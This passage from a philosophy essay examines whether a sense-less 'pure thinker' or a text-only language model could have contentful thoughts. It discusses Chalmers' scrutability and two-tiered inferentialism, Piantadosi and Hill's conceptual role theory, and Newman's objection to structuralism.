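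A pure thinker has nobody to defer to, but Ball's second case may help it. He imagines a lonely Mary who works out all her science alone. She knows that people in a certain brain state, R, have an experience she has never had, and she introduces a name, Q, for what it is like to be in R. Ball thinks she then has the concept without help from a community. A pure thinker could perhaps do something similar, but it would also have to pick out the brain state by its structure.

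Ball's opponents include David Papineau, who holds that we can acquire such concepts only by having the experiences they refer to. Michael Tye once held a similar view, but he allowed that neurosurgery or a miracle might supply the concept instead. Alter reports in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* that Tye later came to argue much as Ball does. Because of exceptions like neurosurgery, Ball limits the claim he attacks to human beings in normal circumstances, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of thinkers, such as Martians who are born with the concept of red.

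A stronger view holds that some thoughts about a color are possible only *while* one is experiencing it. Sundström (2011), in *On imagism about phenomenal thought*, finds no good reason to accept this. While looking at an off-white page, he can think that the light blue of his computer desktop is pretty. This example does little to show that a pure thinker could have the same thought, because Sundström has seen light blue before. But it does suggest that if experience is necessary, it is necessary for acquiring the concept, not for using it each time.

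### Does Mary understand "red"?

Chalmers can accept much of this, since he says only that Mary does not *fully* possess the concept. Ball credits him with suggesting this reply and answers that partial possession does not normally keep people from learning. The man with the sore thigh can learn where arthritis occurs just by listening to his doctor. So if Mary has the concept of red, it is unclear why nobody can tell her what it is like to see red.

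Alter replies for Chalmers' side by distinguishing possessing a concept from *mastering* it. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers may possess the concept but cannot work out that there are infinitely many of them, however well they reason. In Alter's view, Mary possesses the concept *red* in her room and masters it when she sees the tomato.

Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, objects that this explains very little. He compares mastering a concept to mastering the piano, which involves technique, musical sense, improvisation and much else. If we hear that a pianist who gave a bad concert lacks mastery, we still don't know what went wrong. Similarly, someone who believes that one is prime has not mastered the concept of a prime number, but may still be able to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

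Ball's comparison suggests that Mary has some understanding of red. Deference alone hardly amounts to understanding, because it settles what a word refers to without teaching the speaker anything about it. Putnam understood very little about beeches. Mary defers too, but she also knows how red relates to the other colors, what causes it and how people react to it. She lacks the ability to recognize or imagine red, and whatever knowledge comes from seeing it.

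Chalmers doubts that an ideal reasoner in Mary's position could answer any new questions after leaving the room. She might only answer the old ones faster.

Experience is not enough either. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to one with unlabeled splashes of paint. Marianna has now seen red but may not know which splash is red. She has the experience that Mary lacks but has not yet connected it with what she knew before.

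Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, holds that Mary believes that tomatoes are red but does not *grasp* it. He cites Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colors and wrote that his theoretical knowledge could not help him understand their "true nature". Nordby's report is good evidence that a well-informed person can feel that something is missing. But Bourget also thinks people fail to grasp many other things they know. We can calculate with the sun's volume, about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometers, but he suspects we grasp little more than the numeral. If he is right, a pure thinker's grasp of red would be poor in a way that is common among humans.

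### Bodies, space and time

Concepts of bodily action raise the same problem as concepts of color. Someone who has never felt bodily movement could have a theory of walking or dancing, but arguably could not fully possess these concepts. They would also not know how to ride a bicycle, however much mechanics they learned. But a pure thinker might have full concepts of mental actions, such as judging and deciding.

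Chalmers finds space and time harder to classify. He thinks part of our concept of space comes from how space appears to us in perception. He calls this part *Edenic* space, after a story in which things in the Garden of Eden had exactly the qualities they seem to have. In Eden, an apple was red in the simple way it looks red, whereas scientists find only surfaces that reflect light. A pure thinker could not fully grasp Edenic space, but it could understand the geometry that physicists use.

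A pure thinker may lose less with space than with color. In *Three Puzzles*, Chalmers considers a planet where everything, including the people, is twice as big as on Earth. When someone there looks at what they call a one-meter ruler, their experience is plausibly the same as ours, though the ruler is two of our meters long. So perception does not seem to reveal absolute size even to us. Chalmers argues that we pick out sizes, and also left and right, as whatever normally causes certain experiences in us. A pure thinker has no such experiences, so it would have to identify space by its role in physics.

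How much the loss matters also depends on whether anything has Edenic qualities. Chalmers has argued from special relativity that nothing in our world has an Edenic shape, and *Spatial Experience and Special Relativity* (2017) defends the opposite view. A pure thinker lacks a concept of how things appear to us, and if Chalmers is wrong, it also lacks a concept of how they really are.

A concept of time may be easier to acquire without senses, because thoughts come one after another. A pure thinker that can introspect could notice this and so acquire the concept, perhaps even an Edenic one.

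### What language adds

We often think about something by perceiving it and thinking "this". A pure thinker cannot do that. It also arguably has no concept of Barack Obama or of water, because such concepts seem to require a causal connection to the thing itself. The thinker could instead use descriptions, such as *the person with such-and-such characteristics*, as long as it understands the characteristics. But a description may fit the wrong person or nobody at all, so it can't do everything a name does.

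Language removes much of this limitation. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker/talker that received the sentences "Obama was US president from January 2009 through 2017" and "Obama is from Hawaii" could start to use the name and think about Obama. Most people learned about Obama through language too, from conversations and newspapers, and their use of the name traces back partly to the man. If a linguistic community can causally link us to Obama, it could plausibly do the same for a pure thinker/talker. A pure thinker/talker on Earth would use "water" to refer to H2O, while its duplicate on Twin Earth would use it to refer to XYZ.

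A pure thinker/talker could even borrow someone else's "that". If a speaker looks at a stranger and says "That person is hungry", the pure thinker/talker can agree that *that person* is hungry. Its "that" refers to the stranger because the speaker's does.

Words also provide evidence. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it can at least know that it has received this sentence. With enough sentences, it can notice patterns and form hypotheses about the world that produces those sentences. Whether it can also know that the speaker *is* conscious depends on how testimony works. If we may normally believe what others tell us, it could learn scientific laws and much of history.

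It still could not fully master *red*, any more than Mary could. In the 2023 debate, Chalmers likewise argued that language models do not need sensory grounding to think in general, but arguably need it for some kinds of thinking.

### Being able to think something and having a reason to believe it

Nearly everything a pure thinker could *know* about the world depends on introspection. To be justified in believing "I think", it plausibly has to notice that it is thinking. But Chalmers holds that it could arguably have the concepts *I* and *think*, and so entertain the thought, without being able to notice its own thinking.

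A pure thinker that can introspect could also study its own mind scientifically. Suppose it notices that a thought about the number seven interrupts its long proofs after every hundredth step. Nothing in the proofs explains the interruptions, so it might infer that something outside its reasoning causes them. This inference to the best explanation, a kind of reasoning scientists also use, would give the thinker some reason to believe in an outside world.

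Without introspection, it would have no such data. It could still know that there are infinitely many primes, because the proof requires only reasoning, but it could do little more than speculate about what the world happens to contain. If introspection counts as an inner sense, then a thinker with no senses would be almost completely ignorant about the world. It would still think, though, so the sense-thought thesis would still be false.

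Introspection also affects what a pure thinker can think. One of Chalmers' descriptions for picking out something in the external world is *the entity causing this thought*. A thinker that cannot attend to its thoughts cannot use "this thought", so it would need a different description.

### Our world or another one with the same structure

A being with only structural concepts may seem unable to think about our world in particular. Suppose that it forms the hypothesis that there are three quantities that always obey the law

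q = r × s

Force, mass and acceleration obey a law of this form, and so do voltage, current and resistance. The hypothesis is true, but it is no more about forces than about voltages. A much longer hypothesis describing the structure of all of physics would presumably rule out such confusions, but it would be equally true of another possible world in which different things stood in the same relations.

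Chalmers (2018) gives a partial answer in *Structuralism as a response to skepticism*, which defends the view that physical things are whatever plays a certain structural role. On this view, anything that plays the role of electrons is an electron, so a pure thinker that describes the role correctly isn't missing any further fact about what electrons are. This may explain how it could think about electrons in general, but not how it could think about the electrons in our world rather than those in another.

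A pure thinker could use its concept of itself to pick out its own world. If two pure thinkers live in different worlds with the same structure, and each thinks of *the cause of my thoughts*, they are thinking of different things. Each could then describe its own world as the one that contains this cause.

But this works only if the thinker's concept of a cause refers to causation. If it is only the concept of some relation with a certain formal pattern, many relations will fit it, and *the cause of my thoughts* may not refer to anything in particular. The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem of this kind for Bertrand Russell in 1928. Whether a pure thinker can think about its own world therefore depends on what gives a concept like *cause* its content.

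## How inference could give thoughts their content

In his address, Chalmers says that his picture of pure thinkers fits well with a theory of what gives thoughts their content, but he does not set out the theory there. He had sketched it in a 2021 lecture, *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, which builds on his book *Constructing the World* (2012). The argument from conceivability does not depend on this theory, but the theory is his most developed answer to what would make a pure thinker's state a thought about causes, or about the number two.

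The lecture asks what gives any thought its content. When you believe that it is raining, for example, what makes your mental state a belief about rain, rather than about snow or nothing at all? On a crude *causal* theory, a mental symbol CAT refers to cats because cats usually trigger it. *Teleological* theories appeal to the function that evolution gave the system that produces the symbol. *Interpretivists* look for the contents that would make the thinker's actions most rational, and *inferentialists* look at how the thinker uses the symbol in reasoning.

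Chalmers thinks that none of these theories works for every thought. Causal theories are promising for concepts we apply by looking, but seem hopeless for *democracy* or *education*. Inferentialism does better with *democracy*, but it leaves content indeterminate, because we can swap what many symbols stand for without changing any inference. He therefore follows several recent philosophers in combining two theories. Robbie Williams, for instance, combines Karen Neander's teleological theory of perception with an interpretivist theory of everything else.

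In Chalmers' own version, *two-tiered inferentialism*, a few basic concepts get their content in some direct way. All other concepts get theirs from their role in inferences that involve the basic ones. He uses "inference" broadly, to include the step from seeing something to believing it.

### Working out the truth from a basic description

This can work only if a few basic concepts are enough to settle how all the others apply. Chalmers' reason for thinking so goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces of nature. If it could also reason well enough, Laplace wrote, nothing would be uncertain for it. Chalmers gives the reasoner more information than Laplace did and asks it for less. It only has to work out what would be true *if* the information were correct. He defines the relation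 as follows:

*S is a priori scrutable from D when we could know a priori, on ideal reflection, that if D, then S.*

We know something a priori when our justification for it does not come from experience. "Ideal" reflection is not limited by memory, time or intelligence.

Edmund Gettier's example shows what Chalmers has in mind. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones has just sold the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, though Smith has no idea. Smith's inferred belief is true and justified, yet nearly everyone judges that he does not *know* it. The word "know" doesn't appear in the description of the case, and we can reach the verdict without observing anything further. So it is a priori scrutable from the description that Smith lacks knowledge.

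Before Gettier, philosophers usually defined knowledge as justified true belief. Afterward, they tried to repair the definition, eventually with as many as fourteen clauses, but kept finding counterexamples. Chalmers points out that they found them by judging cases, as we just did with Smith. So we can know how a concept applies to a case even if nobody can define it.

Chalmers argues that all truths are scrutable from a base he calls PQTI, which has four parts:

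- P contains the *microphysical* truths, such as where each particle is and what mass and charge it has. In the book's full version, as Chalmers' *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* explains, it also contains truths about larger objects in the language of classical physics.
- Q contains the *phenomenal* truths, about what it is like to have each experience. Chalmers adds them because he thinks that nobody could work out what it is like to see red from physics alone, as the case of Mary suggests.
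- T is a *"that's all"* truth, which rules out anything beyond what the other parts require. Without it, we could not work out that there are no ghosts, because a list of everything that exists does not say that it is complete.
- I contains the *indexical* truths, about who "I" am and when "now" is. A full history of the universe would not tell a reader that it is now March.

The claim is then that for every truth M, the following is a priori:

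PQTI → M

The claim would be trivial if the base could be any size, or if it could include a single enormous number that encodes every truth. Chalmers rules out such encodings and requires that the base use only a few families of concepts, ideally fewer than ten.

Moral truths and deep mathematical truths are hard cases for the scrutability thesis. In the slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, Chalmers suggests that we could deny that these claims have a definite truth-value, idealize the reasoner further or add to the base. These moves make the thesis easier to defend, but each addition makes it less informative. The thesis also draws support from Chalmers and Frank Jackson's argument that physics, indexical truths and a "that's all" truth entail ordinary truths about large objects. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou contends that this argument, the best known for that entailment,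 does not establish its conclusion. The thesis could still be true, and Chalmers' base also includes truths about how things look and feel. But the theory of content assumes the thesis, so any doubt about scrutability is also a doubt about the theory.

### "Water is H2O" on Earth and Twin Earth

To get from scrutability to content, Chalmers extends the thesis from the actual world to *scenarios*. A scenario is a complete way the world might turn out to be, as far as we can tell a priori. Suppose that D is a full description of a scenario *w* in basic concepts. The *primary intension* of a sentence or thought S is a function that assigns it a truth-value at each scenario:

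- S is true at *w* if "if D, then S" is a priori.
- S is false at *w* if "if D, then not S" is a priori.

In 1750, Oscar could not have ruled out that the liquid in his lakes was H2O, or that it was Putnam's XYZ, so both are scenarios for him. A full description of either would cover the physics and everyone's experiences, but it would not use the word "water". If Oscar learned that the clear liquid that he drinks and that falls as rain around him consists of H2O, he could conclude that water is H2O. If he learned instead that it consists of XYZ, he could conclude that water is XYZ, not H2O.

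| Scenario | The drinkable liquid around the thinker | "Water" picks out | "Water is H2O" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O | True |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | False |

Oscar's counterpart on Twin Earth would draw the same conclusions from the same descriptions, so the table is the same for him. The two men differ only in which row describes the place where they live. Their words therefore have the same primary intension but refer to different liquids. This lets Chalmers accept Putnam's example and still hold that the two men share a narrow content. A phrase like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" only approximates this content, since the table would have a row for every scenario, including those where the phrase gives the wrong answer.

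In his slides, Chalmers says that primary intensions are narrow only if two conditions hold. Exact duplicates must share their basic concepts, and the same a priori implications must hold between their corresponding thoughts. Both conditions are plausible for *and* and *not*, but an externalist who believes that even *cause* depends on the thinker's surroundings will reject the first. The theory explains how *water* can have narrow content if the basic concepts do, but it does not show that they do.

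Arithmetic creates a different difficulty. Chalmers assumes that every mathematical truth is a priori, and therefore true at all scenarios. "One plus one is two" and "There are infinitely many primes" then have the same primary intension, so a pure thinker that only proved theorems would seem to have the same thought over and over. Chalmers solves this by giving each simple concept its own intension and treating the content of a thought as a structure built from these intensions. The two theorems combine different concepts, so they have different contents.

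In *Constructing Meanings*, Jason Stanley argues that the theory still does not plausibly account for cognitive significance, the difference between thoughts that can be informative to a thinker and thoughts that cannot, even when both are about the same things. This objection matters for a pure mathematician because nearly everything such a thinker learns is a priori.

### From describing content to explaining it

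So far, this only describes the content of a thought. We have said which conclusions an ideal reasoner *should* draw from each scenario, but "if D, then S" is presumably a priori because of what D and S mean. It would be circular to then say that they mean what they do because the inference is a priori.

Chalmers tries to avoid the circularity by starting with psychology. He takes the inferences that a thinker is actually disposed to make and selects a special class of them, which he calls C-inferences (the C can stand for "constitutive", "compelling" or "conceptual"). A concept then has whatever primary intension makes its C-inferences preserve truth, so that in every scenario where the premises are true, the conclusion is also true.

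Conjunction is the simplest case. Suppose that a thinker has a mental symbol AND and is disposed to make three inferences:

1. From A and B together, infer A AND B.
2. From A AND B, infer A.
3. From A AND B, infer B.

The first inference preserves truth only if "A AND B" is true whenever A and B are both true. The other two preserve truth only if "A AND B" is false whenever A is false or B is false. These conditions cover every possibility, so AND can only mean "and". If the thinker made only the last two inferences, the content of AND would be indeterminate. AND could also be a symbol that always produces a false sentence, since an inference from a false premise can never lead from truth to falsehood.

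Some sets of inferences do not fit any content. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", that lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". In a scenario where A is true and B is false, the first inference requires "A tonk B" to be true, and the second requires it to be false. Chalmers concludes that nobody can possess such a concept.

Most of our inferences should not affect content. Someone may be quick to infer that a bachelor is untidy, but *bachelor* does not mean "untidy man". The inference to "unmarried" does seem to be part of the meaning. We cannot explain the difference by saying that only the second inference is a priori, since that would make the account circular again. So Chalmers looks for psychological signs. Perhaps C-inferences are those that a thinker finds compelling without relying on any further premise, those that the thinker would never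 give up, or those that have a distinctive feel.

Chalmers admits that all three signs are imperfect. A deeply prejudiced person might find the inference to "untidy" just as compelling and never give it up. He considers this problem the most serious objection to his approach and is "far from entirely confident" that anyone can solve it. He seeks only a sufficient condition for having a content, and only in thinkers who have mastered the concept and do not merely defer to others. A solution could therefore leave out the prejudiced person and still explain how some thinkers have thoughts with content.

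### The rules for "knowledge"

No human being could read a full description of a scenario, let alone have a disposition to draw conclusions from it. Chalmers therefore needs to show that simpler inferences can do the same work. His example is a list of rules that a thinker applies in order. Here they are as he gives them in the slides *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, with K(p) for "the person knows that p":

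| Rule | If | Then | Can a later rule overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is not true | not K(p) | No |
| 2 | The person does not believe p | not K(p) | No |
| 3 | The person has a justified true belief in p | K(p) | Yes |
| 4 | The belief rests on a falsehood | not K(p) | No |
| 5 | The belief is true only by luck | not K(p) | Yes |

The thinker goes down the list until it reaches a rule that applies and that nothing can overturn. If no such rule applies, the last provisional verdict stands. If there is no provisional verdict either, the case is indeterminate.

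Suppose Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford, has seen the registration papers, and is right. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply, and by rule 3 he provisionally has knowledge. No later rule changes this, so he knows. In Gettier's case, Smith again provisionally has knowledge by rule 3. But he inferred his belief from the falsehood that Jones still owns the car, so by rule 4 he does not know, and this result is final.

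A driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones and thinks "That's a barn". She has a justified true belief and has not relied on any falsehood, so rule 4 does not apply. But she could easily have been looking at a fake, so by rule 5 she lacks knowledge, unless a sixth rule reverses that verdict.

Someone who reasons by these five rules already treats a very large number of cases as we do, without a definition of knowledge or a picture of a whole world. The rules will not cover every case, and Chalmers expects any finite list to have counterexamples. They use the concepts of truth, belief, justification and luck, and don't mention any color, sound or feeling. A pure thinker that had those four concepts could therefore arguably master the concept of *knowledge* and ask whether it really knew its theorems.

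### Two kinds of basic concept

We can now ask the same question about *truth* and *belief*, and about whatever concepts their rules involve. Chalmers arranges concepts so that each gets its content from those below it, and the questions must therefore stop at some basic concepts. Many concepts in PQTI are not basic. *Charge*, for example, is plausibly the concept of whatever plays a certain role in the laws of physics, a role we can describe using laws, mathematics and what we observe.

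Bertrand Russell thought all our concepts are built from concepts of things we are directly acquainted with, such as the colored patches in our visual field. Rudolf Carnap hoped to construct everything from logical structure. Chalmers thinks we need both kinds of basic concept. His *acquaintance concepts* include those of conscious experience, colors, *I* and *now*, and perhaps those of space and time. His structural concepts include *and*, *cause*, and the concept of one thing holding in virtue of another.

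Chalmers has a fairly clear account of acquaintance concepts. When we see a ripe tomato and judge that it is red, we take our experience at face value. This step should preserve content, so the concept *red* inherits its content from the experience. We then have to explain what makes the experience an experience *of* red. Chalmers doubts that its causes or biological function can explain this. He thinks we may be unable to explain acquaintance, a direct awareness of a quality, in other terms.

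### What is left for a pure thinker

A pure thinker's only acquaintance concepts are *I* and perhaps *now* and concepts of its own mind, so everything else it thinks has to come from structural concepts.

Chalmers classifies these concepts differently in the two works. In the lecture he counts them among the basic concepts, which form the first tier. In the address he puts them in the second tier and says that they get their content largely from their internal psychological role. The difference matters because the lecture relies on the first tier to connect thought to the world. Inferences connect thoughts to other thoughts, but a thought is true because of how the world is. Chalmers says that inference doesn't have to bridge this gap, because basic concepts such as *red* already connect the mind to the world and inference only builds on them. If a pure thinker's structural concepts also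 get their content from inference, almost nothing is left to make that connection. The theory then comes close to the single-tier inferentialism that Chalmers rejected because it leaves content indeterminate, and few of its usual resources remain for answering Newman's problem and Kripke's puzzle about following rules.

In the lecture, Chalmers considers two ways to explain structural concepts. One is that we are acquainted with what they refer to. Perhaps we experience causation when we see one billiard ball hit another, or perhaps we have a purely intellectual acquaintance with causation, laws and logical relations. A pure thinker has no senses, so it would need the intellectual kind. Chalmers takes this idea seriously but does not say how such acquaintance would work.

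In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, an online supplement to the book, Chalmers suspects that any explanation of acquaintance will give consciousness a central role. If this also holds for intellectual acquaintance, only conscious beings could have structural concepts through such acquaintance. We would then have to find out whether a language model was conscious before using the theory to argue that it thinks about anything. It would also be harder for Chalmers to say that his case for pure thinkers leaves open whether thinking requires experience.

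Alternatively, structural concepts could get their content from *structural inferential roles*, which are general patterns of inference that don't depend on links to particular other concepts. For example, the three rules for AND work for any A and B. This account suits a pure thinker much better, whether or not the thinker is conscious. But Chalmers writes that he doesn't have the details of such an account and thinks only that one is not out of the question.

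We are disposed to infer from "A caused B" that A happened, that B happened and that B did not cause A. We might add the inference from "A caused B" and "B caused C" to "A caused C". But all of these inferences still preserve truth if we replace "caused" with "happened before", so they cannot be enough to make a concept a concept of causation.

From "A caused B", a thinker can also infer that if A had not happened, B would not have happened either. This does not follow if A merely happened before B. But to make this inference, the thinker needs the concept of what *would* have happened, which belongs to the same family as *cause*, *law* and *natural necessity*. The inferences would have to give all of these concepts their content at once. In another set of slides, *Primitive Concepts*, Chalmers suggests that concepts of causes and laws may be the hardest to explain.

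The method that worked for AND took for granted a range of scenarios in which A and B were true or false, and asked which assignment of truth-values made the inferences correct. This is legitimate for most concepts, because we can describe the scenarios using the basic concepts. But a description of a scenario may itself use the concept of a law, so we cannot assume the scenarios and then use them to explain what gives *law* its content. Until someone solves this problem, the theory explains how a pure thinker could get from *true* and *believe* to *know*, but not how it could have its most basic thoughts about the world.

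### Meaning without reference

One could avoid the difficulty by not requiring inference to explain truth and reference. Shortly before Chalmers' address, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of the AI company DeepMind defended language models along these lines in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They object to the idea that a model's words are meaningless if nothing connects them to objects. They point out that we understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there is presumably no such thing, and "perpetual motion machine", though there cannot be one.

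Their most detailed example is a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or intelligent ants that use pheromones as stamps. We have never considered most of these possibilities, so the word cannot get its meaning from a list of familiar stamps. Roughly, a stamp in all these cases is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. When people started using credit cards, they immediately understood that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, which philosophers call *conceptual role theory*, a language model with the right relations among its internal states already has an important part of meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* still listed the theory in 2026 as one of three main replies to skeptics.

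The stamp example is good evidence against the view that we learn a meaning by collecting examples. But it does not show that we can do without reference. In each imagined country, "stamp" refers to something, and we can work out what from a description of how people there send letters. A primary intension is supposed to capture exactly this, so Chalmers could use the same example.

In a note to the address, Chalmers writes that Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an *alternative* to content that consists in reference or truth-conditions. The content he ascribes to pure thinkers, he says, is "fully truth-conditional". He needs this stronger kind of content because judgments, his central case of thinking, are true or false. If a state's only content is its relations to other states, we still have to ask what would make it true.

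The contrast is not quite as sharp as the note suggests. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's conceptual role, relevant to only some words. They say that the right relations among concepts let us determine what a word refers to, but they don't explain how. Chalmers' theory could explain this for stamps, as long as something else gives the basic concepts their content.

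They say more about how a network could acquire conceptual roles in the first place, by a technique from mathematical logic called *Church encoding*. To encode one system in another, we find objects in the second system that interact in the way the symbols of the first are supposed to. For example, we can encode "true", "false" and "and" as functions that merely select one of two inputs:

TRUE(x, y) = x

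FALSE(x, y) = y

AND(p, q) = p(q, p)

If p is TRUE, p(q, p) selects its first input, q. If p is FALSE, it selects its second, p itself. So AND(p, q) is TRUE only if both p and q are, as the truth table for "and" requires, though none of these functions has anything to do with truth on its own. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training could adjust a network's weights until its internal states interact in a similar way.

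Piantadosi and Hill argue that a network can discover such roles from text, because the people who wrote the text used these concepts in writing it. Astronomers worked out a theory of gravity in a similar way, from the movements that gravity causes. Mathematicians have also shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a series of measurements along just one. These comparisons make it hard to insist that text *could not* contain enough information. As evidence that models do learn the roles, Piantadosi and Hill cite the models' success at tasks like answering questions and solving quantitative problems, and studies in which the distances between a model's representations of words match human judgments of similarity. The match is weaker evidence for Chalmers' purposes than for theirs, because "bachelor" may be close to both "unmarried" and "untidy",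 and we can't tell from the distances which of the two follows from it.

### What a trained network would need

The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on what we count as an inference. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats inference as a social practice in which people who assert something commit themselves to its consequences, and others keep track of these commitments and ask for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this account to distinguish contributing to the circulation of language, as a model does, from taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) is more sympathetic and suggests that multimodal models could fit a version of Brandom's theory that also takes into account the situations in which we use a word.

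Brandom's theory would be a problem for pure thinkers, whatever it implies about language models. A solitary mathematician with no senses has nobody to hold it to its commitments, so its proofs would seem to have no content. Chalmers avoids this result because his C-inferences are dispositions inside a single thinker. As he notes, Brandom also rejects truth-conditional content, so the two use inference to explain different things.

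For Chalmers, a network would first need states that work like judgments and suppositions. A model that assigns a high probability to "unmarried" after "Every bachelor is" has predicted text, but it may not have judged that bachelors are unmarried. Chalmers concedes that his account presupposes the notions of judgment and inference, so we can't use it to determine which states of a network are judgments. If the models only associate, as Gottlieb and colleagues suspect, they may have the relations Piantadosi and Hill describe without making any of the inferences Chalmers requires.

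The network would also have to treat C-inferences differently from inferences that merely reflect what people often write. We could test this by asking a model to suppose that every bachelor in a town is extremely tidy, and then that every bachelor there has a wife. Someone who has mastered the concept of a bachelor will accept the first supposition and reason from it, but will object to the second or conclude that people in the town use the word differently. A model that did the same across many concepts and wordings would show some of the right dispositions.

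The model could still have copied this pattern from the many texts in which people explain what "bachelor" means. So we would also have to check whether the same internal states produce the right conclusions in cases unlike any in its training data. Piantadosi and Hill agree that we cannot determine a model's meanings from its architecture or training data and have to study how its internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Pavlick the similar view that we should settle the question by examining the models' representations and not by thought experiments alone.

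But such an experiment could show at most that the model's concept of a bachelor is related in the right way to its concepts of a man and of marriage. For Chalmers, those concepts need content too, and we would have to trace them back to basic concepts. In a text-only model without experiences, the basic concepts would again have to be structural.

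## Whether inference alone can fix what a thought is about

If you believe that it is raining and infer that the streets are wet, both beliefs are in your head, but the rain that makes the first one true is outside it. So it seems that a thinker could make all of our inferences and still have nothing that makes one of its states a thought about rain. Chalmers relies mainly on perception to solve this problem for human beings, and a pure thinker has no perception.

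### Swapping what the symbols stand for

Suppose the world contains only three people. Ana is a doctor, and Ben and Cem are not. Ana taught Ben, Ben taught Cem, and there was no other teaching. A thinker has the mental names A, B and C, a symbol D for a property and a symbol T for a relation. It accepts D(A), T(A, B) and T(B, C) and rejects every other sentence of these forms, such as D(B) and T(C, A).

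On the obvious interpretation, A stands for Ana, D means "doctor" and T means "taught". We get a second interpretation if we replace Ana with Ben, Ben with Cem and Cem with Ana wherever they occur:

| Symbol | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | Ben |
| B | Ben | Cem |
| C | Cem | Ana |
| D | Applies to Ana | Applies to Ben |
| T | Holds from Ana to Ben and from Ben to Cem | Holds from Ben to Cem and from Cem to Ana |

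D(A) is true on the first interpretation because D applies to Ana, and true on the second because D applies to Ben. T(C, A) is false on both. The same goes for every other sentence the thinker can form, however complex. If π is the swap, then for any person x and any group G:

x is in G ↔ π(x) is in π(G)

So the swap never turns a truth into a falsehood, and every inference that preserved truth before still does. We could make a similar swap in every scenario, so primary intensions have the same problem.

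On the second interpretation, T does not mean "taught" or anything else we have a word for, but nothing in the thinker's inferences counts against that interpretation. It can be ruled out only if something other than inference fixes what at least one symbol stands for. One symbol is enough here, because if T means "taught", then T(A, B) and T(B, C) can both be true only if A is Ana, B is Ben and C is Cem. If the three had taught one another in a circle, fixing T as "taught" would still leave three interpretations.

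### Why other theories start with the senses

Recent two-tiered theories take these fixed points from the senses. Williams assigns a thinker the contents that make it most rational, but this method alone allows the same swaps. He therefore assumes that perception and action already have content, which he calls *source intentionality*. Following Neander, he explains this content by the functions that evolution gave our perceptual systems.

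Williams thinks even this is not enough. As Chalmers explains in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, perception and action concern only a limited "bubble" around us, so one could still swap everything outside it. Williams rules out these swaps with richer standards of rationality, including those for induction and morality. Chalmers replies that the senses can rule them out. If you can see for 100 meters and have acquired the concept of a meter from sight, you can also think about objects 200 meters away.

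A pure thinker has no bubble, so on Williams' theory only the standards of rationality are left to fix what its thoughts are about. Chalmers is not sure that these standards alone could remove the indeterminacy. Neander's account would not help, because a pure thinker has no perceptual systems for evolution to give functions to.

Pautz starts with conscious perceptual experience, whose content he does not try to explain further, and adds an interpretivist account of thought and language. On his theory, a mind without sensory experience would seem to have nothing that fixes what its other states are about.

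Angela Mendelovici's theory is more favorable to pure thinkers. She holds that some mental states have *immediate* contents, which come from what it is like to be in those states. Other contents are *derived*, and depend on how the thinker would "cash out" a thought in immediate contents. On one version, all immediate contents are perceptual, so a pure thinker could not cash out anything. On another, they include some thin contents that come from the experience of thinking, which a conscious pure thinker could have. These aren't rich enough to supply our ordinary concepts, but they might supply a few structural ones.

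The idea of two tiers does not require the first to be sensory. Chalmers mentions earlier proposals that take for granted the content of a few special words, such as "natural" or "cause". A pure thinker would need something of this kind.

### A description that fits any three pebbles

A pure thinker may seem able to avoid the problem without naming anything in the world, by supposing that there are some things, whatever they are, that stand in a certain pattern of relations. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that structure of this kind is all we know about the parts of the world we do not perceive.

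In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) defined structure exactly. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are related. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever those people are friends, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though dots and lines are nothing like people and friendships.

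Suppose a pure thinker believes that some relation holds from one thing to a second, from the second to a third, and in no other case. For any three pebbles *p*, *q* and *r*, the relation consisting of just the pairs (*p*, *q*) and (*q*, *r*) has this structure, so the belief is true of the pebbles. It would also be true of any other three things. Newman showed that for any structure, if there are the right number of things, some relation among them has that structure.

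So if we know only that the world has a certain structure with respect to some relation or other, we know only how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains why this is so damaging to Russell. Knowledge of the external world should depend on observation, but once we know the number of things, the rest of the description follows by logic. A pure thinker's grand hypothesis about physics would likewise have almost no content.

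Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that Russell can also be read as saying that we know the structure of the relations that *actually* hold between objects, which is far from trivial. This reading helps people, who may already have some of those relations in mind. It is less clear that it helps a pure thinker, because we have yet to explain how such a thinker could have any particular relation in mind.

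### Natural properties and laws

Newman considered the objection that the relation among the pebbles is a cheat because it is only a list of pairs. Suppose we name four events *a*, α, β and γ, and define a relation by listing only the pairs that join *a* to each of the other three. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the same pairs without being a mere list. To exclude it, we would have to say that it is unimportant. Newman thought that importance would then have to be a basic feature of the world, which he found absurd.

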